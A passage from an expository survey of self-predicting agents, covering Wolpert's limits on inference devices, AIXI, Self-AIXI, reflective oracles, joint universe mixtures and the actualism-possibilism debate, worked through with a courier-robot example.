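Making D more accurate doesn't help, because this robot does the opposite of whatever D predicts, even if D is right about every other robot in the city. But the argument requires D to give a definite answer, and the robot must be able to get that answer before it acts and be free to take either action. The forecast can be correct if D puts it in a sealed envelope and the robot can't run D itself, or if D takes an hour and the offer expires after a minute. If D may announce a probability and the robot may act at random, a randomised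 fixed point can keep the forecast correct.

D could also avoid a wrong answer by never answering. This would happen if it tried to simulate the contrary robot step by step. The simulated robot would run D, which would start simulating the robot again, and neither would finish.

In a self-simulating agent, the forecaster is part of the agent, so the forecast is usually available to the agent before it acts. The courier that charges because it expects to turn back defeats its own forecast just as a contrary courier does, though few designers would build a contrary courier on purpose. An agent that sets its first action itself at least doesn't have to forecast the decision it is about to make.

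### Wolpert's inference devices

The contrary robot is a program that reads its own code. David Wolpert derives similar limits for physical devices in general, without assuming that they run programs or can refer to themselves. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he observes that devices for prediction, observation and memory have a common structure. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a simpler version of the theory.

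Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe, past and future. An inference device is a pair of functions on U, X and Y. The setup X(u) is the device's configuration in history u, including the question it is to answer. The conclusion Y(u) is its answer, yes or no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. A fact about the world, such as tomorrow's weather, is a third function on U, Γ, which takes at least two values.

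The device infers Γ if, for every value g that Γ can take, there is some setup x such that

Y(u) = yes exactly when Γ(u) = g, for every history u with X(u) = x

One can set up the device so that its answer to "is it g?" is guaranteed to be correct. Wolpert's smallest example has three histories.

| History | Setup | Conclusion | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

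Setup 1 tests whether the fact is 1, and it correctly gives the answer yes in history a and no in history c. Setup 2 tests whether the fact is 2. It occurs only in history b, where it correctly gives the answer no.

The second answer is right only because setup 2 never occurs when the fact is 2. Wolpert accepts that a device can meet his definition even if it is right only by accident. This makes his impossibility results stronger, since they rule out even this weak kind of success.

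His first result is that no device can infer every fact. One fact a device can't infer is its own conclusion, because one of the questions about it is "will you answer no?". The right answer is yes exactly when the device answers no, so either answer is wrong.

A device can also fail to predict facts outside itself. Wolpert considers a deterministic universe containing a predictor that is asked a question at 10 o'clock and answers it at 11. Under the laws of physics, all the states of the universe in which it answers yes at 11 evolve into a set of states at noon. The predictor is asked whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. If it answers yes, the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could work out the whole future from the forces and positions of everything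 in the present. Wolpert's result shows that if this intellect is part of the universe and has to give its answers there, some of them can't be guaranteed to be correct.

The proof makes no assumption about the laws of physics. It holds even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and for devices more powerful than any computer. It still holds if the device gives its answer after the event, or if someone has already put the correct answer into its program. Adding a second device to handle the questions the first cannot answer does not help, because the two together form a larger device that also has questions it cannot answer.

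Wolpert also explains why these limits often don't matter in practice. For any single fact, some possible device can infer it, and people rarely need a device that can infer every fact. A courier can reliably forecast its battery level even if it can't correctly answer "will you answer no?".

### Two devices that predict each other

A self-simulating agent could have a planner and a self-model that predict each other. Wolpert's second result limits such pairs. It shows that two devices can't both infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other.

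Suppose two distinguishable devices were each guaranteed to answer questions about the other correctly. Setting up the first to answer "Is the other's answer yes?" would guarantee that their answers match, while setting up the second to answer "Is the other's answer no?" would guarantee that they differ. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur together, which would require the answers to match and differ at once. So if people can configure an agent's planner and self-model independently, at most one of them is guaranteed to be right about the other.

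Wolpert's stricter notion, strong inference, is closer to simulation. One device strongly infers another if it can put the other into any chosen setup and then correctly answer either question about the other's conclusion. He compares such a device to a universal computer, which can run any other computer's program. No device can strongly infer itself, and no two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not distinguishable.

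This limit resembles the counting argument for simulation. For each setup of the second device, the first needs two setups, one for asking whether the second device's output is yes and one for asking whether it is no. Each of these occurs only with that one setup of the second device, so the first device's setups divide the possible histories more finely than the second's do. If the second device also strongly inferred the first, each division would have to be finer than the other, which is impossible.

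### What an approximate self-model can escape

An approximate self-model can require less computation than an exact simulation because it leaves things out. Wolpert's results concern guaranteed answers, and an agent may accept answers that are usually right, so whether the results apply to approximate self-models has to be checked separately.

Wolpert adds a probability distribution over histories and uses it to define a device's accuracy. For each question, he subtracts the probability of a wrong answer from the probability of a right one, using the setup that makes this difference largest. The accuracy is the average of these differences over the questions. It is 1 if the device is always right and 0 if it does no better than a coin toss.

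A device's accuracy about its own conclusion is always 0, because it is always right about "will you answer yes?" and always wrong about "will you answer no?", whatever the probabilities are. Allowing approximate answers therefore does not avoid the first result.

The limit on pairs is much weaker once errors are allowed. Wolpert gives an example in which two distinguishable devices predict each other with accuracies arbitrarily close to 1. Their setups clash only when one device has to match the other's answer while the other has to give a different one, which is rare in this example. If the setups clash 4 per cent of the time, each device can have an accuracy of about 0.98.

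This works because the setups are correlated. If each device has two equally likely setups, independent of the other device's, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. Both can reach 1/2, for instance, by always being right about one question and guessing on the other. If one device is always right, the other can only guess. The first then matches the second's answer half the time and contradicts it the other half, and the second has no information about which is happening.

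A device that simulates a good predictor can also predict badly if the predictor is slightly unreliable. If the predictor always gets a fact right, any device that strongly infers the predictor can also infer that fact. But Wolpert constructs a predictor whose accuracy about a fact is close to 1, and a second device that strongly infers the predictor but has an accuracy of 0 about the same fact. The second device can simulate the predictor only in histories where the predictor does no better than chance. Similarly, if a courier tests its self-model on ordinary trips but runs it only in emergencies, the tests may be a poor guide to how the model will perform.

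A coarse model does no better than an exact one against a contrary robot. If the model predicts "accept", the robot declines, no matter how many steps the model took. A forecast of a quantity can still be accurate enough if the agent's reaction to it is small. Suppose the courier tells a customer when it will arrive, then drives a little more slowly because of its own forecast and arrives two minutes late. The forecast is still good enough if the customer allows five minutes either way. But if the customer asks only whether the parcel will come before noon, and the courier has forecast 11:59, the two-minute delay makes the answer wrong.

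## Learning to predict one's own actions

An agent can predict its own actions without reading its program by recording what it does and learning from the record, much as it learns about its surroundings. For example, a courier robot that has turned back on nine of its last ten low-battery trips has good evidence that it will turn back on the next one.

The theory of universal agents studies an ideal form of this learning, in which the agent weighs every hypothesis in a very large class. The agent's predictions become reliable if the class contains the true hypothesis. When the agent is learning to predict its own actions, the true hypothesis is its own policy, which depends on what it has learned.

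### AIXI

AIXI learns about its environment but has no self-model. It predicts observations with a weighted mixture of environments:

m(o | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(o | h, a)

The sum covers every environment ν that a program can generate, and w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after history h. Environments with shorter programs start with more weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after each observation. If r is the reward that comes with observation o, the value of an action is

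Q\*(h, a) = Σ m(o | h, a) · [ r + γ · max Q\*(hao, a′) ]

with the sum over observations and the maximum over the next action a′. AIXI takes the action with the highest value, which requires a search through all possible futures at every step. No program can carry this out, so AIXI and any environment that contains it lie outside the class. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, AIXI's predictions may therefore never converge to the truth in an environment that contains another AIXI.

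### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace most of this search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps the mixture m and adds a second mixture, over policies π that might be its own:

s(a | h) = Σ w(π | h) · π(a | h)

When the agent takes action a, it updates the weight of each policy by Bayes' rule:

new w(π) = w(π | h) · π(a | h) / s(a | h)

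It then uses both mixtures to value its actions:

Q(h, a) = Σ m(o | h, a) · [ r + γ · Σ s(a′ | hao) · Q(hao, a′) ]

Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. Its formula differs from AIXI's only in the last term, where an average over the actions it expects to take replaces the maximum. It looks for the best action now, assuming that its later actions will follow its predictions.

Suppose a courier is considering two policies, "cautious" and "bold", which differ only in how often the courier turns back when the battery is low. It then turns back once.

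| Policy | Weight before | Probability of turning back | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Bold | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The products add up to 0.55, which was the predicted probability of turning back. Dividing each product by 0.55 gives the new weights, and the predicted probability of turning back on the next low-battery trip rises to 0.77. If a job pays 10 when the robot drives on and loses 5 when it turns back, the expected payoff of accepting falls from 1.75 to −1.59, so the robot declines the job after a single observation of its own behaviour.

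A Self-AIXI courier has no built-in charging rule, so it chooses by the same formula when the battery is low. If driving on has the higher value, it drives on, even if its self-model predicted otherwise. This action shifts the self-model's weight from "cautious" to "bold". As the self-model gradually learns to predict the improved choices, the courier's next choices improve on those. Meulemans and colleagues describe the effect for agents that plan k steps ahead. Once the self-model predicts the results of k-step planning, planning another k steps is roughly equivalent to planning 2k steps ahead, and so on.

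### When Self-AIXI matches AIXI

The main theorem of Catt and colleagues states that as time passes, the expected difference between the value of the best possible policy and the value of Self-AIXI's policy goes to zero. Both values are calculated with the mixture m, under which the best possible policy is AIXI's. The theorem has three conditions:

- The true environment has positive weight in the environment mixture.
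- Self-AIXI's own policy has positive weight in the policy mixture.
- Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", which limits how much worse its behaviour may be after actions it does not normally take.

The proof first shows that the self-model's predictions converge to the agent's actual behaviour, because the agent's true policy has positive weight. The agent then gains almost nothing by choosing the best single action over the one it predicted, because it already predicts the best one. The remaining step is to show that a policy with almost no room for one-step improvement is close to optimal.

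This last step needs the off-policy condition. Call the difference between the optimal value and the agent's value its shortfall. The expected shortfall after the action that makes it largest must be at most 1 + α times the expected shortfall after the agent's usual actions, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. If the average gain from a one-step improvement is below β, the average shortfall is then below

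β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the bound is 0.18. With α = 0.2, the condition fails and there is no bound.

A courier robot can violate the condition by avoiding the situations in which it would learn about itself. Suppose it considers two policies that both decline every offer but differ in what they would do after accepting. When the battery is low, one would drive on, which earns 10, and the other would turn back, which loses 5. The robot gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so it values an acceptance at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 and declines. Its weights stay the same because both policies decline every offer, so it declines the next offer too. If it ever accepted, it would drive on, because that is the better choice at that point. Its true policy is therefore the first one, which has positive weight, but the robot never learns that it follows this policy.

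Catt and colleagues conjecture that the off-policy condition holds except for some exotic classes of environments. The courier's problem doesn't look exotic, though the class of policies in the example is far smaller than the classes they have in mind.

Random exploration is one remedy. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) drops the off-policy condition for a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random, and proves that the agent's value eventually comes within a chosen margin ε of the optimum. If the courier accepted one offer in a hundred at random, it would soon see itself drive on, and its self-model would improve.

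Exploration can permanently harm an agent. Catt and colleagues chose convergence to AIXI as their standard partly because stronger standards require too much exploration. According to earlier work they cite, agents that explore enough to meet those standards are certain to die eventually. The standard used by Kim and Lee compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation, so a courier that fell into a canal while exploring counts as optimal if no policy could get it out.

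The theorem of Catt and colleagues also leaves open whether the mixture m matches the true environment. For Self-AIXI to perform as well as AIXI there, m must correctly predict what would happen if AIXI took over. Self-AIXI may not learn this from experience, because AIXI might take actions that Self-AIXI never tries.

Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction with approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI on five small problems. Each agent searched through 500 simulated futures before each decision. The AIXI approximation chose its later actions in these simulations at random, while the Self-AIXI approximation used a learned prediction of its own choices. The scores are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

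| Problem | Random later actions | Predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock, paper, scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Self-prediction clearly helped on three problems and made little difference on the other two. But each score comes from a single run, and an agent that expects to act at random has a very poor self-model. Both agents also searched, so the experiment does not test whether self-prediction can replace search.

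### The grain of truth

The grain-of-truth condition requires the true hypothesis to have positive weight. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced it in 1993 for players who learn to predict one another.

The true policy needs only a small positive weight in the mixture, called a grain of truth. If that weight is 1/1,000, the mixture gives every sequence of actions at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the true policy gives it. The mixture's predictions can therefore be worse than the true policy's by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, in total over the agent's life. If the weight is zero, there is no such limit, because Bayes' rule can't raise it.

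For a self-predicting agent, the condition is circular, because the agent's policy depends on the class that must contain it. Suppose a designer picks a class of policies, works out how Self-AIXI would act with that class, and finds that the resulting policy is not in it. The designer can add the policy, but this changes the self-model and therefore the values of actions, so the agent may switch to a policy that the enlarged class also lacks. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same loop for two agents that model each other. The designer needs a fixed point, which is a class that already contains the policy of the agent that learns from it.

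Catt and colleagues assume that such a class exists and leave the search for one to future work. They mention that a mixture can be put into its own class by adding it with some weight and scaling down the other weights. This works because averaging a mixture with itself changes nothing. But Self-AIXI's policy picks the best action given the mixture s instead of following s itself, so adding that policy changes the average.

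Using the class of all computable policies does not solve the problem either. Self-AIXI's mixture over that class is not computable, and there is no reason to expect the policy built on it to be. Like the robot that does the opposite of its forecast, the agent acts on a prediction about itself, and enlarging the class of ordinary programs leads to a predictor that no program in the class can match.

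### An oracle that may toss a coin

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An oracle usually cannot answer every question about the programs that consult it. A reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle.

The programs can use random numbers. A question to the oracle has the form "Is the probability that program T outputs 'accept' greater than p?" If T always finishes and its true probability is q, the oracle must follow these rules:

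- If q is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If q is less than p, it answers no.
- If q equals p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Now take a courier that does the opposite of its prediction. Let q be its probability of accepting. The courier asks the oracle whether q is greater than 1/2, declines if the answer is yes, and accepts if the answer is no.

1. If q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes. The robot would always decline, so q would be 0.
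2. If q were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no. The robot would always accept, so q would be 1.
3. If q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. If it says yes half the time, the robot accepts half the time, and q is 1/2 as required.

The only consistent probability is one half. The robot still does the opposite of each answer, but it can't make that probability wrong. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to explain why the oracle must be free to randomise.

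The value 1/2 comes from the threshold in the robot's question. If the robot asked whether its probability of accepting was greater than 0.7, and again did the opposite of the oracle's answer, the consistent probability would be 0.7, and the oracle would answer yes 30 per cent of the time.

Some programs that query a reflective oracle have several consistent probabilities for the same action. Suppose a courier asks the oracle whether its probability of accepting is greater than 1/2, then accepts if the answer is yes and declines if it is no. Its probability of accepting can consistently be 0, 1/2 or 1. The oracle's answers determine which of these fixed points holds, so they help determine the courier's behaviour as well as describe it.

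A program can estimate a probability q by querying the oracle. It first checks whether q is greater than 1/2. If so, it checks 3/4, and if not, 1/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow q down to an interval of width 1/1,024. No program can simulate its whole run step by step and still have time to use the result, but it can estimate its own behaviour with these queries, without simulating anything, because the oracle supplies answers that the program couldn't compute.

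The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. If a program accepts with probability 0.6, declines with probability 0.3 and never finishes with probability 0.1, the oracle divides the remaining 0.1 between accepting and declining. It treats the probability of accepting as some number from 0.6 to 0.7 and uses that number to answer all questions about the program.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein then showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that at least one of them is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answer probabilities. But the program cannot compute how close its current guess is, so it cannot guarantee a dependable answer by a deadline.

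### A class that contains Self-AIXI

Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build the class of policies that Self-AIXI needs. The class contains every policy that a randomising program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all computable policies. They show that it also contains a suitable self-model s. For each policy in the class, s gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the policy gives it.

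The class must also contain the policy that picks the best action given s. A program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action to any precision, but it may still fail to choose. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program that refines its estimates until it can tell which is higher will run forever.

The oracle can break the tie. Let Q(accept) and Q(decline) be values between 0 and 1, and build a program that outputs "accept" with probability

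½ · [ 1 + Q(accept) − Q(decline) ]

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2 and accepts if the answer is yes. With values of 0.62 and 0.58, the probability is 0.52, so the agent accepts. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which is harmless because both actions are equally good. This procedure is a program with access to the oracle, so Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class. Kim and Lee also note that their agent needs random tie-breaking when it relies on a reflective oracle.

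Wyeth and colleagues prove this in two settings. In one, the agent's environment mixture is computable to any desired precision. In the other, the environments may use the same oracle as the policies, which makes it possible to list and mix a very broad class of environments. Sharing an oracle is a strong assumption for separate agents, but Wyeth and colleagues consider it sensible for one agent's beliefs about itself and its environment.

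This meets the second condition of the convergence theorem but not the third. Wyeth and colleagues call the off-policy condition "slightly unnatural" and note that nobody has shown it holds for any combination of policies and environments. So the convergence of the original Self-AIXI, which doesn't explore randomly, still depends on an unproven assumption.

They also find an inconsistency in the 2023 paper's definition of an action's value. One equation uses the policy weights from before the action, whereas the rest of the paper suggests that the action should update them. The difference can be large. Suppose the cautious policy accepts 20 per cent of offers and the bold one 80 per cent, and the courier gives them equal weight. With the old weights, accepting is worth 1.75, as before. If the courier treats accepting as evidence that it is bold, the weight of "bold" rises to 0.8, the predicted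 probability of turning back falls from 0.55 to 0.34, and accepting is worth 4.9.

The announcement post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth* says that the paper's application to Self-AIXI suggests an embedded version of AIXI. Self-AIXI itself is not embedded, because it learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its observations.

### One predictor for actions and observations

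Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their agents have one mixture, ρ, over "universes". Each universe λ gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its observations. The self-model and the environment model are two parts of the same mixture:

ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) · λ(a | h)

ρ(o | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(o | h, a)

The agent updates the weights after each action and again after the observation that follows, so an action can change its beliefs about the environment and an observation can change its beliefs about itself.

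Suppose a manufacturer installs cautious controllers in robots for hilly districts and bold ones in robots for flat districts. A courier robot that doesn't know its controller or district considers two possible universes, one where it is cautious and the district is hilly, and one where it is bold and the district is flat. It then turns back when its battery is low.

| Universe | Weight before | Probability of turning back | Weight after | Probability that the next road is steep |
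|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious robot, hilly district | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| Bold robot, flat district | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

When the robot turned back, the probability of a steep road rose from 0.55 to 0.71. Self-AIXI would have learned that it was probably cautious, but its forecast for the road would have stayed at 0.55 because it keeps no record of the connection between controllers and districts.

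The same reasoning applies to actions that the robot is only considering. If it imagines driving on, the weight of the bold universe rises to 0.89 and the probability of a steep road falls to 0.36. Driving on does not change the road, so it is debatable whether the robot should use this lower probability when it chooses. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the version in which it does. The connection matters most in games between embedded agents.

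An agent can use this mixture to choose actions in two ways. An embedded Bayes-optimal agent ignores its self-model and uses the environment part of the mixture to plan the best policy, choosing the best action at each step of the plan as AIXI does. A one-step planner follows Self-AIXI and chooses its next action on the assumption that its self-model will choose all later ones. Both agents learn to predict themselves, but only the one-step planner simulates itself to make a decision.

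For the planning to make sense, ρ must give every possible history a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues call this a "grain of uncertainty". Without it, ρ has no forecast for actions the agent is certain not to take, just as a support-restricted model returns only failure for them. Adding a universe in which everything happens at random satisfies the condition.

If ρ also has a grain of truth, its joint predictions of actions and observations converge to the true probabilities. The true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's initial weights and planning method. Changing the initial weights therefore also changes what the agent has to learn, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the true environment doesn't depend on the agent's initial beliefs.

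Without a fixed point, a joint predictor has the same problem as AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together, using a mixture over everything a program can generate. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the resulting agent lies outside that class and fails to learn from some sequences that no program could produce. Their own agents avoid this by using either a reflective oracle or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which predicts universes whose programs may consult the predictor. They prove that such an inductor exists, but this proof, too, doesn't provide a method that a robot could run.

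### Predicting a value instead of an action

Hibbard's earlier self-modelling agent also has a single model for itself and its environment, but the model predicts the discounted utility that will follow an action, not the agent's later actions. After t steps, the agent records this value for each past action aᵢ:

( uᵢ + γ·uᵢ₊₁ + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱ·uₜ ) / ( 1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ )

It rounds the result to one of a finite set of numbers. The division corrects for the fact that recent actions have had less time to produce utility. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a courier accepted an offer three steps ago, with utilities of 0, 0 and 1 since then. The discounted sum is 0.81, and dividing by 1 − γ³ = 0.271 gives about 3.0. One step earlier, the action's value was 0, so values for recent actions can change a lot as more utilities come in.

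The agent then looks for the program that best accounts for its actions, observations and recorded values together. Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight, so a program 10 bits longer than its rival is chosen only if it makes the history more than 1,024 times as likely. Hibbard's agent uses only the best program, whereas AIXI keeps a mixture of all the candidates.

AIXI and Self-AIXI calculate their mixtures perfectly, so a faster processor could never improve their decisions. Hibbard's agent has limited resources and can't simulate a faster version of itself. But it can learn from its history that its values rose after earlier upgrades, and predict a similar rise after the next one.

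However, the recorded values come from the agent's past behaviour. If the courier used to get lost in the harbour and has since bought a better map, its low values for harbour jobs are out of date. The model has to learn how the map changed the results, which it can do only if the history contains enough examples of similar changes. Hibbard does not prove that the model will learn this.

Kim and Lee study a related agent, AIQI, in the setting of AIXI, and they have a proof for this one. AIQI has no environment model. It predicts the total discounted reward over the next H steps for each action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction but occasionally acts at random. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a horizon of 44 steps covers 99 per cent of the discounted total.

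The total of an action's H rewards is known only after the last one arrives, so AIQI inserts totals into its history at intervals of at least H steps. It keeps a separate predictor for each possible position in the interval, so one is always available for the next action. For any margin ε, Kim and Lee can choose the horizon and the other settings so that AIQI's value eventually comes within ε of the optimum.

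AIQI also needs a grain of truth. The totals it predicts depend on its later actions, which in turn depend on those predictions. A self-model that predicts only one number per action therefore has the same circularity as one that predicts the actions themselves.

### What these models idealise

All of these models except Hibbard's assume unlimited computation. Self-AIXI considers only its next action when choosing, but it still needs an exact average over infinitely many policies, environments and futures. Catt and colleagues describe replacing search with prediction, but this reduces computation only in approximations. A reflective oracle provides fixed points without using any computation time, and limit-computability places no bound on the time needed to find them. Hibbard argues that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits and replaces infinite sets with finite ones, which makes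 his agent computable in principle. But he acknowledges that the resources needed to find the best program grow exponentially with the length of the history, so a real agent would have to approximate it.

The models also leave out the time an agent spends thinking. Even in the embedded models of Meulemans and colleagues, the agent receives an observation only after it has acted, however long the calculation took. In a real environment, a courier that spent an hour on its self-model would miss any offer that expired sooner.

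None of the ideal agents is built around an abstraction in the strict sense, a map to coarse states that have their own law of motion. AIXI, Self-AIXI and the embedded agents use complete histories, and their hypotheses predict every action or observation in full detail. These agents favor short programs, but that does not mean they favor coarse models, which leave details out, because a short program can generate a very detailed world.

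An individual hypothesis may contain an abstraction. For example, the policy "turn back below 20" divides all histories into two groups by their latest battery reading and predicts the same action for every history in a group. But the theory doesn't require such hypotheses or give them any special role, and the mixture weights still depend on the whole history.

Hibbard's agent and AIQI come closer, because they reduce a whole future to one rounded number. This maps detailed outcomes to coarse ones, but it provides no rule for how the coarse outcomes change over time. A predicted value of 3.0 for accepting an offer does not determine the courier's next action or its value a minute later, so the agent cannot run a simulation on these numbers alone.

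The experiments approximated Self-AIXI using simplified hypotheses. The predictor, Context Tree Weighting, averages over hypotheses that each predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones. It learns its probabilities from the whole history, so two histories with the same recent symbols can still lead to different predictions. Catt and colleagues measured the resulting agent's performance but not how faithful the simplified hypotheses were, and their convergence theorem does not cover the error these hypotheses introduce.

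## Choosing an action by simulating oneself

An agent with a self-model still has to turn the model's predictions into a choice. With the courier robot's payoffs, accepting is worth 15p − 5, where p is the probability that the robot will complete the delivery, so the robot should accept only if p is above 1/3.

Suppose an agent simulates a job 1,000 times. If it uses only its environment model, it assumes that it will keep driving. If it also uses its self-model, it takes each later action from that model.

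| Simulation | Deliveries | Failures | Average payoff of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model alone | 900 | 100 | 8.5 |
| Environment model and self-model | 200 | 800 | −2 |

The streets, the traffic and the battery drain are the same in both rows. The difference comes from 700 runs in which the battery falls below 20 on the way. In these runs, the robot drives on to the door in the first simulation but turns back in the second.

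The self-model lowers the estimate by 10.5 but saves the robot only 2 per offer, because the robot gets 0 instead of losing 2 on average. If the habit had interrupted fewer runs and p had been 0.5, accepting would have been worth 2.5, and the robot would have accepted with either estimate. The self-model would then have improved the forecast without changing the choice.

Polceanu and Buche (2014), in *Towards A Theory-Of-Mind-Inspired Generic Decision-Making Framework*, proposed an agent that simulates its surroundings, other agents and itself, which they called "simulation in the simulation". They tested the idea with a program that played Angry Birds, a game in which the player launches birds at pigs. The program simulated many shots at slightly different angles and, for some birds, different moments for triggering a special ability. Picking the shot that killed the most pigs in simulation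 did not give the best results, because the environment model was slightly wrong and a shot could set a record in the simulation but fail in the game. Polceanu and Buche recommend considering a range of results instead of a single lucky one. The courier faces the same risk when it compares many options, because the option with the highest simulated payoff is often one the model overestimates.

The Angry Birds program tried every option at each stage and did not predict which one it would pick, so it tested the simulation of the environment but not the use of a self-model.

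### What the robot will do and what it could do

A designer might object that the robot gives up too easily. The road is open and the battery holds enough charge, so the robot could accept, ignore its charging habit and earn 8.5 on average.

Moral philosophers disagree about a similar question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the standard case. A graduate student needs comments on a paper before a job talk, and Professor Procrastinate has to decide whether to agree to write them. She is able to write the comments, but if she agrees, she will freely choose not to. Her three options rank in the same order as the courier's.

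| Professor Procrastinate | Result for the student | Courier | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and writes | First-rate job offer | Accepts and completes the delivery | 10 |
| Declines | Second-rate job offer, with someone else's comments | Declines | 0 |
| Agrees and does not write | No job offer | Accepts and turns back | −5 |

Possibilists hold that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her, while actualists hold that she should decline, because of what would happen if she agreed. Both sides accept that she could write the comments and that she won't, but they disagree about which of these facts should determine her choice.

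Holly Goldman (later Holly M. Smith) introduced the case in 1978. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) defends an actualist answer, which values an option by what would actually happen if the agent took it, including what the agent would do afterwards. The courier gets −2 by valuing the option this way.

The main argument for actualism is that possibilist advice can lead to the worst outcome. If Procrastinate follows it and agrees, the student gets no offer. A friend who knew Procrastinate well would tell her to decline. Christopher Woodard makes the same point about self-interest, which is closer to the courier's situation. Smith would benefit from a flight, but he is afraid of flying and would not board. It seems foolish for him to buy the ticket just because he could board.

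Possibilists reply that actualism excuses people too easily, since Procrastinate escapes a duty only because she is disposed to neglect it. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he should kill one today, even though he could refrain from killing anyone on either day. The possibilist Fred Feldman answers the argument from advice by imagining a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If lives depend on his turning right, adults should tell him to turn left, but he still ought to turn right. Advice to Procrastinate may likewise be good to give but false.

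Many possibilists add a conditional duty that Procrastinate should decline if she won't write. This brings the two sides closer in practice, because the courier's forecast is this kind of condition.

Jackson and Pargetter think Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that she ought to say yes and then write. This looks like a contradiction, since she can't do both. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they reply that she ought to say no only because she would not write if she said yes. If she did say yes and write, that reason would disappear, and she would have done everything she ought. But this doesn't settle which answer she should give now, and a robot's controller has to output one action.

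Goldman later proposed a test that a robot could use. A future action counts as one the agent can take only if the agent would take it if it now wanted to. The courier can simulate accepting while intending to drive on. If the charging rule is fixed, the simulated robot still turns back at 19, so the courier should not count on driving on. If the planner can switch off the rule before leaving, the simulated robot reaches the door, and "switch off the rule and accept" becomes an available option worth 8.5.

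The designer's objection is therefore correct for some robots. A courier with a fixed rule differs from Procrastinate, who could write when the time came, because it could not drive on. Even a possibilist has no reason to give it credit for driving on.

The actualist calculation is the better guide to the present choice for earning payoffs, and it also leads the courier to compensate for its faults. Suppose the courier can charge before setting out, at a cost of 2 for the delay, and then succeeds with probability 0.9. Charging first is worth 6.5, and a planner that takes its habit into account chooses it. A planner that assumes it will always keep driving values leaving at once at 8.5, so it does that instead and loses 2 on average.

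The possibilist figure is useful for a different decision, whether to remove the courier's habit. If the courier has only the two original options, the habit reduces the best available payoff from 8.5 to 0. Removing it is therefore worth 8.5 to the designer per offer of this kind, if the habit has no other benefits.

### Replanning on the road

So far, a fixed rule has decided what the courier does when its battery is low. Many agents instead choose again at every step, so the self-model has to predict the choices that the agent's planner will make later.

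Suppose the planner keeps control throughout the journey and uses the same payoffs as at the depot. When the reading drops to 19, turning back is worth −5, while driving on is still worth about 8.5. The robot drives on, so the charging habit no longer affects the job. But the robot can still turn back if the planner uses different payoffs on the road. For example, the planner might subtract 15 from the value of driving on for the risk of an empty battery, which it left out at the depot. Driving on is then worth about −6.5, so the robot turns back.

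| What controls the robot below 20 | What it does | Value of accepting, at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed charging rule | Turns back | −2 |
| Planner with the depot's payoffs | Drives on | 8.5 |
| Planner that subtracts 15 for the risk | Turns back | −2 |

In the middle row, actualists and possibilists recommend the same choice, because what the robot will do is also the best it could do. In the last row, they disagree even though no fixed rule is involved. Replanning therefore helps only if the later planner judges the options in a way the earlier planner would endorse. Replanning also comes too late to undo an acceptance, because giving up carries a penalty of 5.

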